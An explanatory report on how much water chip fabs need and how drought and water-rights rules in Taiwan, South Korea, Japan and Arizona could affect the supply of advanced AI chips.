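# Drought, Water Rights and the Supply of Advanced Chips

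## Why chip factories need water, and where advanced AI chips are made

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Fabs need a large, steady flow of water, and they purify much of it far beyond drinking standards. The fabs that make processors and memory for artificial intelligence (AI) are concentrated in a few places, chiefly Taiwan and South Korea, with more under construction in Arizona. Taiwan has recurring droughts, and central Arizona is a desert. Anyone who depends on AI chips therefore needs to know whether fabs can keep making them during a drought.

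How much a drought disrupts chip supply depends on how much water each fab takes, whose supply the authorities cut first, how much water the fab can reuse or buy from elsewhere, and how quickly lost production reduces chip deliveries. These factors matter because a fab cannot simply wait for rain, given how wafers are processed.

### What the water does

A wafer for an advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps and spends months in the fab. Machines coat it with a thin film, project a pattern onto the film with light, etch away the material that the pattern leaves open, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. This cycle repeats dozens of times. Most of these steps leave the wafer dirty. Etching leaves chemicals and residue. Polishing rubs the wafer against a pad wet with gritty slurry, and some of the grit stays on the surface. The next layer would bury anything left there, so the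 fab washes the wafer between steps and rinses it with water each time.

Tap water would leave minerals on a wafer as it dried, much as it leaves spots on a glass. Chip factories therefore rinse wafers with ultrapure water, which has been treated to remove almost all particles, salts, organic matter and gases. *Ultrapure Water for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a technical guide from the equipment maker MKS, lists wafer cleaning, wet etching, solvent processing and polishing among the uses of this water, with polishing one of the largest.

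The smallest features on a leading-edge chip measure a few tens of nanometres or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so a particle far too small to see can join two wires that should stay apart or leave a gap in a wire. Either fault can ruin the chip. The size at which a particle can do this, which engineers call the "killer particle size", shrinks with each generation of chips. Global Water Intelligence, a water-industry publisher, reports that the limits of measurement have not improved as the killer size has fallen. A fab with unexplained chip failures may therefore struggle to tell whether its water was the cause.

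Dissolved substances do subtler harm. Traces of metal change how transistors behave, through mechanisms that vary by metal. *Behavior of metal deposition from high purity water during wafer rinsing process* cites an industry roadmap that set the limit for critical metals below one part per trillion, or one gram in a million tonnes of water. Organic matter can leave a film on the wafer, and dissolved oxygen can form bubbles that spoil the patterning step, according to *Water Treatment for Photolithography Rinse & Develop Processes*, a page from the water-treatment vendor Filtox.

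Limits on impurities tighten as chip features shrink. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Ultra-Pure Water Used in the Electronics and Semiconductor Industries* allows 300 micrograms of organic carbon per litre for features wider than five micrometres, but only one microgram for features of 65 to 32 nanometres. That size was state of the art around 2010, and features have shrunk a good deal since. Smaller features may also require more water. An executive at the chemicals company Lanxess told Global Water Intelligence that stricter cleaning at the 5-nanometre generation and below raises the volume of ultrapure water used per wafer. Lanxess sells purification materials, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the claim is consistent with the increase in manufacturing steps with each new generation.

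So water problems can reduce a fab's output even when the supply doesn't run out. SEMI's *Ripple Effects* (2025), a study by the chip industry's trade association, warns that even minor fluctuations in water quality can compromise the product. During a drought, a shrinking reservoir tends to hold saltier or muddier water, and the fab's treatment plant has to handle that change while the volume of water is also falling.

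### Cooling, scrubbing and the cost of a stop

A good part of a fab's water goes to cooling and cleaning exhaust air, and never touches a wafer. The clean rooms need a constant temperature and humidity, and the machines inside them give off a great deal of heat. Chillers carry that heat to cooling towers, which shed it by letting some of the water evaporate. Scrubbers spray water through the machines' exhaust to absorb acidic, alkaline and toxic gases before the air goes outside. Cooling towers and scrubbers can use much less pure water than rinsing wafers requires, but a fab needs both to control the conditions in its clean rooms and vent its machines safely.

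Fabs run day and night, all year, partly because their machines are expensive and lose value whether or not they are working. Each costs millions of dollars, and the most advanced cost hundreds of millions. A sudden halt can also ruin wafers that carry weeks of work, because a freshly cleaned surface starts to react with the air and some steps have to follow one another within hours. Restarting takes time because engineers have to check each machine before using it on good wafers, and ultrapure water picks up contamination from pipes when it sits still in them. SEMI lists idle time, recovery costs, late deliveries and lost revenue among the results of a water disruption.

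An orderly slowdown does less damage because a fab with a few weeks' notice can cut its wafer starts (the number of wafers entering production) and use its remaining water to finish those already in the line. Customers would receive fewer chips only months later. In 2026, however, the most advanced lines have little spare capacity to make up the lost output afterwards. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, describes sustained full use of the 3-nanometre lines at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of such chips.

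### Terms and units

People who argue about a fab's water "use" often mean different things, either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a fab takes in from outside, whether or not it later returns it. Consumption is the part that does not go back to the local supply, mostly because it evaporates. To keep running in a shortage, a fab needs its full withdrawal every day. Its neighbours have more reason to care about consumption, provided that the fab's treated wastewater goes back somewhere they can draw on it. If the wastewater runs out to sea, they lose all the water the fab withdraws.

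A drought is a temporary period of unusually low rain, river flow or storage, while water stress is the long-run ratio of water withdrawn to renewable supply in a river basin. Taiwan is wet but depends on seasonal rain and modest reservoirs, so one season without typhoons can cause a drought. Central Arizona is dry every year, yet it can draw on large stores of river water and groundwater that take years to run down. A map of water stress can therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether a fab will have water next spring. SEMI studied 140 production sites in 89 river basins and found that water scarcity currently affects only 16% of them. That finding is useful for the long run but gives little idea of how any one site would fare in a bad year.

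The units vary by country. One tonne of water is one cubic metre, or about 264 US gallons. An acre-foot, the usual measure in the western United States, is the water that would cover an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 tonnes. A flow of 10,000 tonnes a day is thus about 2.6 million gallons a day, or roughly 3,000 acre-feet a year. SEMI's figure of up to 10 million gallons a day for a single fab comes to about 38,000 tonnes. (SEMI calls this consumption, although a fab discharges part of the water it takes in.)

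### The three parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. A finished accelerator combines parts from different factories, often in different countries. The processor is leading-edge logic, a chip made with one of the newest manufacturing processes. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips with vertical connections running through them, so that data reaches the processor quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. In the most common method, CoWoS, TSMC mounts them side by side on a base with very fine wiring and then fixes the assembly to a larger board. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its notes on chip supply that virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS.

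Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies leading-edge logic, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging as the principal bottlenecks in AI chip production, all in tight supply since 2023. A drought that stopped production of any one of them could hold up finished accelerators. The four leading AI chip designers took only about 11% of leading-edge logic in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use it. The same four designers took over 90% of high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. If logic wafers ran short, AI firms could in principle outbid phone makers for the remaining supply, but they would have almost no other customers to outbid for that memory and packaging.

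### Where the logic comes from

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The Taipei research firm TrendForce put its share of the foundry market at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TrendForce put Samsung of South Korea second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, as Evertiq reported in *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These are shares of revenue from both old and new processes, so they do not measure leading-edge logic on its own. IDC counts a much wider market, and Zeng expects TSMC to have 44% of it in 2026. Epoch AI credits TSMC with the vast majority of the world's capacity for the newest processes.

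TSMC has rivals in advanced chipmaking. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre-class chips on sale in the first quarter of 2026, before any product with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). (Names such as "2-nanometre" identify a generation of technology and no longer match the size of any feature.) Samsung has also won orders for some AI accelerators, Zeng reports. Intel, the main American alternative to TSMC, makes its newest processors in Arizona, in the same desert as TSMC's American fabs.

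Shares by country are harder to pin down, and the usual figures are old. TrendForce's split, which Evertiq also carried, describes 2023: Taiwan had 68% of the capacity at the 16/14-nanometre generation and newer, the United States 12%, South Korea 11% and China 8%. For the generations that rely on extreme ultraviolet light, roughly 7 nanometres and newer, Taiwan had nearly 80%. TrendForce forecast at the time that Taiwan's share of the wider group would fall to 60% by 2027 and that the American share would rise to 17%. Both moves are in the expected direction, since TSMC is building abroad, but it is building at home faster. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company raised its planned investment in Arizona to US$265 billion and also said that it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan. 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language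 account of the October call, gives the schedule for the newest logic:

| Place | What TSMC is doing there | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | Raising output of 2 nm chips at several plants | Since late 2025 |
| Tainan, Taiwan | Adding two 3 nm fabs | First half of 2027; first half of 2028 |
| Arizona, United States | Installing machines in its second fab, for 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
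| Japan | Preparing its second fab, for 3 nm | 2028 |

Until TSMC's second Arizona fab starts up, all of its 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre wafers come from Taiwan. Those two generations made up 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 张 reports. Its Taiwanese sites are in Hsinchu in the north and in Tainan and Kaohsiung in the south. They draw on different rivers and reservoirs, so a dry season that empties one city's supply may not affect another's.

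### Where the memory comes from

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the Korean firm SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the sum is 101 because of rounding). A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold US$8.7 billion of this memory in the third quarter, against US$7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein based the estimate on regional export statistics, so it is much rougher than company accounts. Counterpoint expects that Samsung could become the largest supplier in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

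Samsung and SK hynix both produce in South Korea, and together they had more than four fifths of the market in the second quarter. For water, the location of their plants matters far more than which company is ahead. Bernstein's method shows roughly where the plants are. It counts exports from South Chungcheong province, where Samsung packages its memory stacks, and from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, where SK hynix has its production bases. Gyeonggi surrounds Seoul, so fabs there share a region with the country's largest concentration of people. Micron makes most of its memory chips in Taiwan and Japan, so the supply of this component also depends partly on Taiwan.

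Memory makers also have little spare capacity. According to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网, revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory, rose 369% in a year to nearly US$200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipment volume grew only about 4%. Counterpoint does not expect the main new memory fabs to start production until 2028.

### Where the packaging happens

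Packaging is the second most concentrated of the three, after the newest logic, and has grown fastest. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI estimates from industry reports that it was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. For 2026, TrendForce cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 a month at TSMC and another 50,000 to 60,000 at outside packaging firms, which would give TSMC between two thirds and three quarters of the total. The largest outside firm, ASE, is also Taiwanese.

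TSMC's packaging plants have so far been in Taiwan. The company plans to build some in Arizona, but it is also planning more on the island. In July 2026 the head of Taiwan's science council said that TSMC would build three more packaging plants at the science park in Chiayi, in the south-west (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park*, 2026). An accelerator whose processor is made in Arizona may therefore still need to be packaged in Taiwan before it can be used.

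## How much water a fab needs

The machines in a fab use several times as much water as the fab takes in, because the fab cleans and reuses much of its wastewater. Journalists and companies call either quantity the fab's "water use", often without saying which they mean. Engineers draw up a water balance to find out what a fab would need in a shortage.

### The water balance

A water balance compares all the water entering a site with all the water leaving it over the same period. The standard applied in the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025) requires a site to map its inflows, losses, storage and outflows.

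Gross use is the total flow to the rinsing baths, scrubbers, cooling towers and everything else, counting the same water each time it passes through. Part of that flow is recycled water from the fab's own treatment plant, and the fab withdraws the rest from outside. What it withdraws eventually leaves as vapour, mostly from the cooling towers, or as discharge to a sewer or treatment works. A little also goes out in sludge and waste chemicals. Over a year, when changes in tank levels hardly matter, two equations hold:

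- withdrawal = gross use − recycled flow
- withdrawal = evaporation and other losses + discharge

The recycling rate is the recycled flow divided by gross use, so the first equation can also take this form:

withdrawal = gross use × (1 − recycling rate)

A fab with a gross water use of 50,000 tonnes a day would withdraw 17,500 tonnes a day at a 65% recycling rate and 5,000 tonnes at 90%.

TSMC publishes enough data to estimate a water balance for the whole company. Its annual report for 2025 gives total water use as 151 million tonnes, which is the tap water and reclaimed water that its Taiwanese fabs and its subsidiaries took in. *A Practitioner of Green Power*, the environmental chapter of its sustainability report, gives 319 million tonnes of recycled water and 98 million tonnes of discharge. Gross use was therefore about 470 million tonnes, of which about 68% was recycled. Subtracting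 discharge from intake leaves about 53 million tonnes that evaporated or left in other ways, which is TSMC's consumption in the strict sense. These sums assume that all the figures cover the same sites. If the recycled water comes from the Taiwanese fabs alone, their recycling rate was about 71%.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula works only if the recycling rate and the gross use cover the same water. TSMC also reports an "average process water recycling rate", which ranged from 85.4% to 90.3% between 2021 and 2025. Applying that rate to the 470 million tonnes would give a withdrawal of 46 to 69 million tonnes, less than half the actual figure. The process rate presumably excludes cooling-tower water.

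Evaporation also limits how much water a fab can recycle. TSMC's losses in 2025 were about 11% of gross use. A fab losing water at that rate couldn't recycle more than about 89% unless it evaporated less or collected a little water from other sources, as TSMC's fabs do from rain and air-conditioning condensate. Recycling mainly reduces discharge. With losses of 11%, a fab that recycles 65% of its water returns about two thirds of its withdrawal as wastewater, while one that recycles nearly 90% returns almost nothing but consumes about as much water.

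When a fab recycles most of its water, a small drop in the recycling rate greatly increases the amount it must withdraw. A fab whose rate falls from 90% to 85% has to withdraw 50% more. An annual average can also hide what happens in the hottest weeks, when cooling towers evaporate the most water.

### TSMC's Arizona fabs

TSMC says its first fab in Phoenix needs 4.75 million gallons of water a day (about 18,000 tonnes) and has a recycling rate of 65%. To achieve that rate, a treatment plant cleans industrial wastewater for reuse in scrubbers and cooling towers, according to Orion's *TSMC Arizona begins construction on new industrial water plant*. TSMC is building a larger plant that should start in 2028 with a recycling rate of 85% and later reach 90%.

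It is unclear whether the 4.75 million gallons a day is the fab's gross use or only what it withdraws from the city. Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025) gives it as the fab's daily use, "65% of which is recycled water", which describes gross use. The city would then supply only about 1.7 million gallons a day. Hupka (2025), in *TSMC Building Water Reclamation Plant to Reduce Draw On Municipal Supply*, writes that the company recycles about 65% of the municipal water it uses in the fab, which could fit either meaning. If the 4.75 million gallons is withdrawal, gross use is 4.75 ÷ 0.35, or about 13.6 million gallons a day.

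The table shows the withdrawal calculated both ways, in millions of gallons a day. Its last row uses the "95% or greater" rate that the US government expected for the site in NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024).

| Recycling rate | Withdrawal if 4.75 million is what the fab takes in now | Withdrawal if 4.75 million is gross use |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (now) | 4.75 | 1.66 |
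| 85% | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 1.36 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.24 |

TSMC's own projection supports the middle column. AZBEX, an Arizona construction newsletter, reports that the company expects the first fab's demand to fall below 1.2 million gallons a day at a rate of 90%. That is close to the 1.36 million in the middle column, and a rate of just over 91% would give 1.2 million. The projected figure is more than double the 0.48 million in the right-hand column, and a company advertising its water savings is unlikely to overstate its future demand by that much.

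TSMC's accounts give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Tap water use at its subsidiaries, including the one in Arizona, rose by 9.7 million tonnes between 2023 and 2025, while new fabs in Arizona and Japan were starting up. A withdrawal of 4.75 million gallons a day would account for about 6.6 million tonnes of that rise over a full year. The 4.75 million figure therefore most likely already allows for recycling, and multiplying it by 0.35 again would understate the fab's current water needs almost threefold.

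AZBEX gives 5.7 million gallons a day for the second fab and 17.2 million for all three, which leaves about 6.75 million for the third. If these figures also allow for 65% recycling, the three fabs would withdraw about 4.9 million gallons a day if recycling rose to 90%. But Orion describes the new plant as serving only the first two fabs. With the third still at 65%, the total would be about 9.7 million gallons (37,000 tonnes) a day. The site's demand therefore depends as much on when TSMC extends the plant to the third fab as on the recycling rate it advertises.

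### TSMC's total water use

TSMC's company-wide figures have grown quickly, partly because newer totals cover more. The table is in millions of tonnes.

| Year | Tap water, Taiwanese fabs | Tap water, subsidiaries | Total with reclaimed water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 76.1 | 6.7 | – |
| 2022 | 96.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2023 | 92.5 | 8.5 | 114 |
| 2024 | 94.6 | 14.6 | 129 |
| 2025 | 108.9 | 18.2 | 151 |

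The available figures for TSMC's water use in 2020 and 2024 probably don't measure the same thing. The figure in circulation for 2020, 70.6 million tonnes, fits the company's series for tap water in Taiwan, which stood at 76.1 million tonnes in 2021. Culpium's *Washed Wafers vs Washed Cutlery, TSMC Braces for Drought* gives about 130 million tonnes for 2024, more than 80% above the 2020 figure, but that total also includes reclaimed water and TSMC's subsidiaries, according to the company's 2024 annual report.

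On a like-for-like basis, TSMC's use of Taiwanese tap water rose 43% from 2021 to 2025, or about 9% a year. *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2022) found that water use at 16 Taiwanese electronics makers, including TSMC, rose 6.1% a year from 2015 to 2020. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs took slightly less tap water in 2024 than in 2022, while reclaimed water and the subsidiaries met the extra demand. The fabs' tap water use then rose 15% in 2025.

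Taiwanese tap water is the part of the total most exposed to a drought on the island. TSMC's figures by science park show that it took 98,000 tonnes a day in Hsinchu, 62,000 in central Taiwan, 120,000 in Tainan and 19,000 in Kaohsiung. These add up to 109 million tonnes a year, which matches the total for the Taiwanese fabs. TSMC's share of the regional supply was 14.8% in Hsinchu, 12.4% in Tainan, 3.9% in central Taiwan and 1.1% in Kaohsiung. The same percentage cut to regional supply would therefore affect far more of TSMC's water in Hsinchu than in Kaohsiung.

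### Water per wafer

Across the whole company, TSMC withdrew 151 million tonnes of water in 2025 and shipped the equivalent of 15 million 12-inch wafers, the standard size for advanced chips, counting smaller wafers by area. That is a withdrawal of about 10 tonnes per wafer. Gross use was about 31 tonnes per wafer.

Estimates of ultrapure water per wafer are often near 10 tonnes too, but ultrapure water is only one part of gross use, so the similarity to TSMC's withdrawal is largely a coincidence. *ThirstyFLOPS* (Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues, 2025), a model of the water footprint of supercomputers, uses 5.9 to 14.2 litres of ultrapure water, depending on the manufacturing process, for generations from 28 to 3 nanometres. These figures give sensible totals only if they are litres per square centimetre, which works out to 4 to 10 tonnes for a 12-inch wafer. Real Estate Daily News cites an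 industry estimate of 2,200 to 3,000 gallons, or 8 to 11 tonnes.

The average of 10 tonnes per wafer includes both old and new processes, and a leading-edge wafer probably takes more. In 2025 TSMC used 153.3 litres of water per mask layer, which is one round of patterning on one wafer. At that rate, an average wafer would have 55 to 66 layers, depending on whether the measure includes reclaimed water. A wafer with more layers should need more water, unless newer fabs use much less per layer.

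New fabs use a good deal of water before they ship much. Plants still qualifying their production lines took about 20% of TSMC's tap water in 2025, and without them the average would have been 122.3 litres per layer. Water use also varies among established fabs. TSMC's *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report* gives the change in water per layer at each certified site since its base year. The largest decrease and the largest increase are in two parts of the same Tainan fab, one of which uses 65.2% less water per layer and the other 51% more.

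Water per wafer can also be used to check the Arizona figures, and it points the other way. Real Estate Daily News reports a target of about 20,000 wafer starts a month for TSMC Arizona. If the first fab made that many and withdrew 4.75 million gallons a day, it would take about 27 tonnes per wafer, nearly three times the company average. If 4.75 million were gross use, the fab would withdraw a little under 10 tonnes per wafer, almost exactly the average. The projection of 1.2 million gallons still deserves more weight because it comes from the company and concerns this fab. The wafer target comes from a property newsletter and may not refer to one fab. An advanced fab in a desert should also need more water than the average TSMC plant. Even so, the 4.75 million gallons may be a planning figure for full output, with some margin.

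### Why South Korean figures are so much larger

South Korean planners commonly allow 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes of water a day for each new fab, eight to eleven times the figure for TSMC's first fab in Arizona. TSMC's entire complex in Tainan takes about as much, some 120,000 tonnes a day of tap water and 62,000 of reclaimed water. At TSMC's average of 10 tonnes per wafer, 150,000 tonnes a day would be enough for 450,000 wafers a month.

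Differences in size probably explain much of the gap. "Fab" has no fixed meaning. In Arizona, each construction phase counts as a fab, while TSMC's Fab 14 in Tainan has at least seven phases. A large memory fab in South Korea can hold several production lines in one building. The number of processing steps also matters. The first Arizona fab, which makes 4-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips, is projected to use 4.75 million gallons a day, and the second, planned for 3 or 2 nanometres, 5.7 million. That is only a 20% increase, so a newer process cannot account for an eightfold gap.

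Whether a fab makes memory or logic should also affect its water use, but the available figures cannot be compared directly. Jiang and colleagues measure water use by chip area for processors and by storage capacity for memory. A memory wafer has fewer wiring layers than an advanced processor wafer, so it should need less rinsing and polishing. That would make the Korean figure harder to explain without very high output.

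The planning figure may also include spare capacity, or leave out savings from recycling. SK hynix cut water use at its Korean sites by an average of 170,000 tonnes a day in 2025, according to Financial News' *We Saved Enough Water for 550,000 People to Use in One Day* (2026). That is as much as planners allow for a whole new fab. Samsung treats and discharges about 160,000 tonnes a day from several campuses, according to Asia Business Daily's *Reusing Wastewater for Semiconductor Production*. Planners have good reason to estimate high, since a pipeline is hard to enlarge later. Tom's Hardware's *Power and water lag the fabs* also reports that water supply in South Korea is already behind the chipmakers' building schedule. The planning figure is best read as an upper limit on what one very large fab might withdraw.

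### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat water withdrawal as consumption. *Why the future of chips depends on water* (2026), from the asset manager Robeco, says TSMC consumed 101 billion litres in 2023. That figure was its tap water intake, which excludes reclaimed water. TSMC took in a total of 114 million tonnes that year and discharged 76 million, so it consumed about 38 million. TSMC's own charts label tap water intake as "consumption", and Roussilhe and colleagues found that company reports often don't clearly distinguish withdrawal from consumption.

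Estimates of water per wafer can be wrong if they rely on capacity instead of actual production or water use. TSMC had the capacity to make more than 16 million wafers in 2024. Dividing the 129 million tonnes of water it used that year by this capacity gives about 8 tonnes per wafer, which is too low because the fabs were not full. Water supply plans can make use look too high because they give the planned capacity of the pipes. The first phase of the Yongin chip cluster in South Korea is to receive 265,000 tonnes a day, according to Asia Business Daily's *'120 Trillion' Yongin Semiconductor Cluster Industrial and Domestic Water Supply Facility*, but its fabs may take years to use that much.

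The Yongin figure also covers a whole campus, as do many figures cited for a single fab. *Arizona's Semiconductor Boom Sparks Environmental Concerns* (In Business Phoenix) projects that TSMC's Phoenix facility will consume more than 17 million gallons a day. That is the combined demand of three fabs before the new recycling plant reduces it, and some of the water would return to the city as wastewater. The one fab now making chips there uses at most 4.75 million gallons a day.

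## Who gets water first in a shortage

TSMC's first fab in Arizona takes in thousands of tonnes of water a day but holds no right to any river. It buys its water from the City of Phoenix, which gets part of its supply from a canal operator with a federal contract for Colorado River water. Most fabs get their water through a similar chain, so their supply in a shortage depends on rights that somebody else holds.

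A fab's access to water in a shortage depends first on its supplier's claim. The supplier holds a right to a river, a contract for water stored behind a dam, or permission to pump groundwater, and that claim ranks above or below others on the same source. Access also depends on how the supplier divides a cut among its customers, which most water law does not govern. A supplier with several sources can keep a fab supplied even when one of its rights ranks low, provided its pipes can carry the other water to the fab.

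### Taiwan

In Taiwan water belongs to the state, and users register rights for a stated purpose and volume. Article 18 of the Water Act ranks the purposes in this order:

1. household use and public water supply
2. agriculture
3. hydropower
4. industry
5. navigation
6. everything else

When there is too little water for all registered users, Article 20 gives priority to the higher-ranked purpose. Among users with the same purpose, the older right has priority. The authorities may change the ranking for a particular river or a government-designated industrial zone.

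Industry ranks two places below farming, but fabs are less exposed than that suggests. The ranking applies to whoever holds the right to the source, so a factory with its own river intake ranks behind the rice fields. Fabs in the science parks mostly buy tap water from the state-owned Taiwan Water Corporation. The company draws that water from rivers and reservoirs as public supply, the top category, so it has priority over irrigation at the source.

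Under Article 19, if a source cannot meet the needs of public supply and no other source is available, the authorities may restrict, suspend or revoke the rights of every lower-ranked category. If this causes a rights holder serious loss, the authorities set compensation, which the public water supplier pays. Article 20-1 requires similar payments when a newer right with a higher-ranked purpose displaces an older one.

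At the tap, a different set of rules applies. The Ministry of Economic Affairs leads the response to drought under the Disaster Prevention and Protection Act, which includes a power to requisition water rights in an emergency. The ministry also has directions for rationing tap water in four stages:

| Stage | What the utility does | Effect on a fab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowers pipe pressure at off-peak hours | Little, if the fab has storage tanks |
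| 2 | Stops non-essential uses such as street washing and cuts large users by 5% to 20% | A direct percentage cut |
| 3 | Shuts off districts in turn, or the whole area at set hours | Interrupted supply unless the ministry makes an exception |
| 4 | Supplies fixed amounts, to residents first, then hospitals, defence and business | Behind homes, hospitals and the military |

The first three stages correspond roughly to Taiwan's yellow, orange and red alert levels. A 20% cut would reduce the supply to TSMC's Hsinchu plants by about 20,000 tonnes a day. In the worst case, water that had first priority when drawn from the river would have only fourth priority when delivered through the tap.

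### South Korea

Korean fabs depend on rivers and on the large dams that even out their flow. Users need a permit under the River Act to draw river water, and the authorities can reduce the permitted volume in a drought. State-owned K-water controls the water stored in multipurpose dams and sells it under contract to cities and industrial estates. Users who were drawing from a river before a dam existed keep an older claim to the river's natural flow.

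South Korea's drought rules for multipurpose dams have four levels: attention, caution, alert and serious. As a drought worsens, dam operators first cut surplus releases, then the flow that keeps the river healthy, then irrigation water. They cut household and industrial supply last, at the "serious" level, so industry ranks above farming and level with homes.

That equal rank protects fabs less near Seoul than it might elsewhere. The fab clusters planned at Yongin will depend on the Han River system, which also supplies most of the capital region's people. SK hynix's cluster is to draw on the Namhan River, a branch of the Han, at Yeoju. The government plans to supply Samsung's complex from Hwacheon, a dam built for hydropower, and from the Paldang reservoir downstream. A drought severe enough to reduce industrial supply there would also affect millions of homes. The government would have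 to choose between homes and fabs, and the dam rules do not rank one above the other.

### Japan

TSMC's Japanese subsidiary, JASM, has a fab in Kikuyo, near the city of Kumamoto. The area gets almost all its drinking water from the ground, and the fab uses groundwater too. Under Japan's Civil Code, ownership of land extends below the surface, and courts have generally let landowners pump the water beneath it within reasonable limits. Japan has no national system of ranked groundwater rights, so most controls are local.

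Kumamoto Prefecture's groundwater ordinance treats groundwater as a shared public resource. Around Kumamoto City, anyone who wants to run a large well needs the governor's permission and must plan to save water and return some to the aquifer. In 2023 the prefecture raised the share of pumped water it expects large users to return from a tenth to roughly all of it. JASM's first fab takes about 3 million tonnes a year, and the company has agreed to return more than that, partly by paying farmers to flood fields so that water soaks into the ground.

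The ordinance does not rank water users by purpose or by date, as Taiwan does. If the water table fell, the prefecture would have to manage the shortage through permits and negotiation. An aquifer responds to a dry year far more slowly than a small reservoir does, which gives officials time. But a drought could make it harder for a fab to keep a promise to replace the water it pumps, because farmers would have less river water for flooding their fields, which refills the aquifer.

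### Arizona's rules

Arizona, like most of the western United States, allocates river water by prior appropriation, which gives the better right to whoever first put the water to use. In a shortage, the newest users can lose all their water before the oldest lose any. The purpose of the use hardly matters, so a hay farm with a right from 1900 comes ahead of a city with a right from 1970.

Laws and court rulings give the three Lower Basin states of the Colorado River fixed shares in a normal year: 4.4 million acre-feet for California, 2.8 million for Arizona and 300,000 for Nevada. Arizona's main user is the Central Arizona Project, a canal that carries the river's water 336 miles to Phoenix and Tucson. Congress authorised it in 1968 and, to win California's support, put the canal behind California's 4.4 million acre-feet in a shortage. Farms along the river in western Arizona also hold older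 rights than the canal's. According to *Colorado River Shortage*, nearly all of the canal's water has lower priority than the water used in California and western Arizona.

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's dams, applied this ranking in its 2026 water budget. It started with Arizona's 2.8 million acre-feet, subtracted the year's cuts, and then subtracted 1.17 million for Arizona users with rights equal or senior to the canal's. The canal could draw on what remained. Whether the canal also ranks below the four Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) is still in dispute. The Central Arizona Project rejects that ranking and objected when the government's draft study used it.

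The canal has its own ranking, set by contract. A small block of older water ranks first. Below it are the tribal pool and the municipal and industrial pool, which serves cities, towns and businesses. The pool for non-tribal farms ranks below both. Homes and factories rank equally within the cities' pool, so TSMC has the same priority as any Phoenix household. According to the Central Arizona Project's *Colorado River Reductions*, the 2026 shortage cut Arizona's water by 512,000 acre-feet, or 30% of the canal's normal supply, and the priority system put the loss on farms. Cities still bore some of it because they have acquired water in the farm pool. The City of Phoenix (2026) told federal officials in March that it had already lost more than 37,000 acre-feet a year that way.

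Groundwater follows separate rules. Under Arizona's Groundwater Management Act of 1980, anyone who wants to pump more than a small amount in the Phoenix area needs an existing right, a permit, or status as a water provider. The law also requires developers of new housing to show, before selling lots, that they have a 100-year water supply, or to get water from a provider that has already passed this test for its whole service area. A fab on its own site is not a housing subdivision, so the test does not apply to it. TSMC relies on Phoenix for water, and the city has passed the test.

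The test does not guarantee against a shortage, because it measures long-run supply using assumptions that can fail. In 2023 the state stopped approving new subdivisions around Phoenix that relied on groundwater alone, after its model showed that the aquifer could not meet a century of projected pumping. *More Elusive Than Ever*, a report from Arizona State University, counts over 311,000 lots in older subdivisions that depend on groundwater and have enrolled in a district that must replace what they pump. The district's plan lists 77,141 acre-feet a year of supplies for this, but the report expects about half of those supplies to face cuts year after year. The district will need other water and may seek it from the same sources as the cities.

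### The 2026 Colorado River plan, from the river to the fab

The rules for sharing shortages on the Colorado River expire at the end of 2026. The seven states that use the river failed to agree on new ones, so in August the federal government issued its own. By then the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, had fallen to record lows. *Oro Valley's Colorado River water will be cut in 2027* (De Leon, 2026) reports that each was about 26% full in November, after a year in which Lake Powell received 39% of its normal flow.

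The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) reduces the Lower Basin's water from 7.5 million acre-feet to 6.25 million in both 2027 and 2028. Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. NPR's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up* describes Arizona's loss as a mandatory 27% cut to its Colorado River supplies in each year through 2028. That is about 940 million tonnes a year, roughly six times the water TSMC takes in worldwide.

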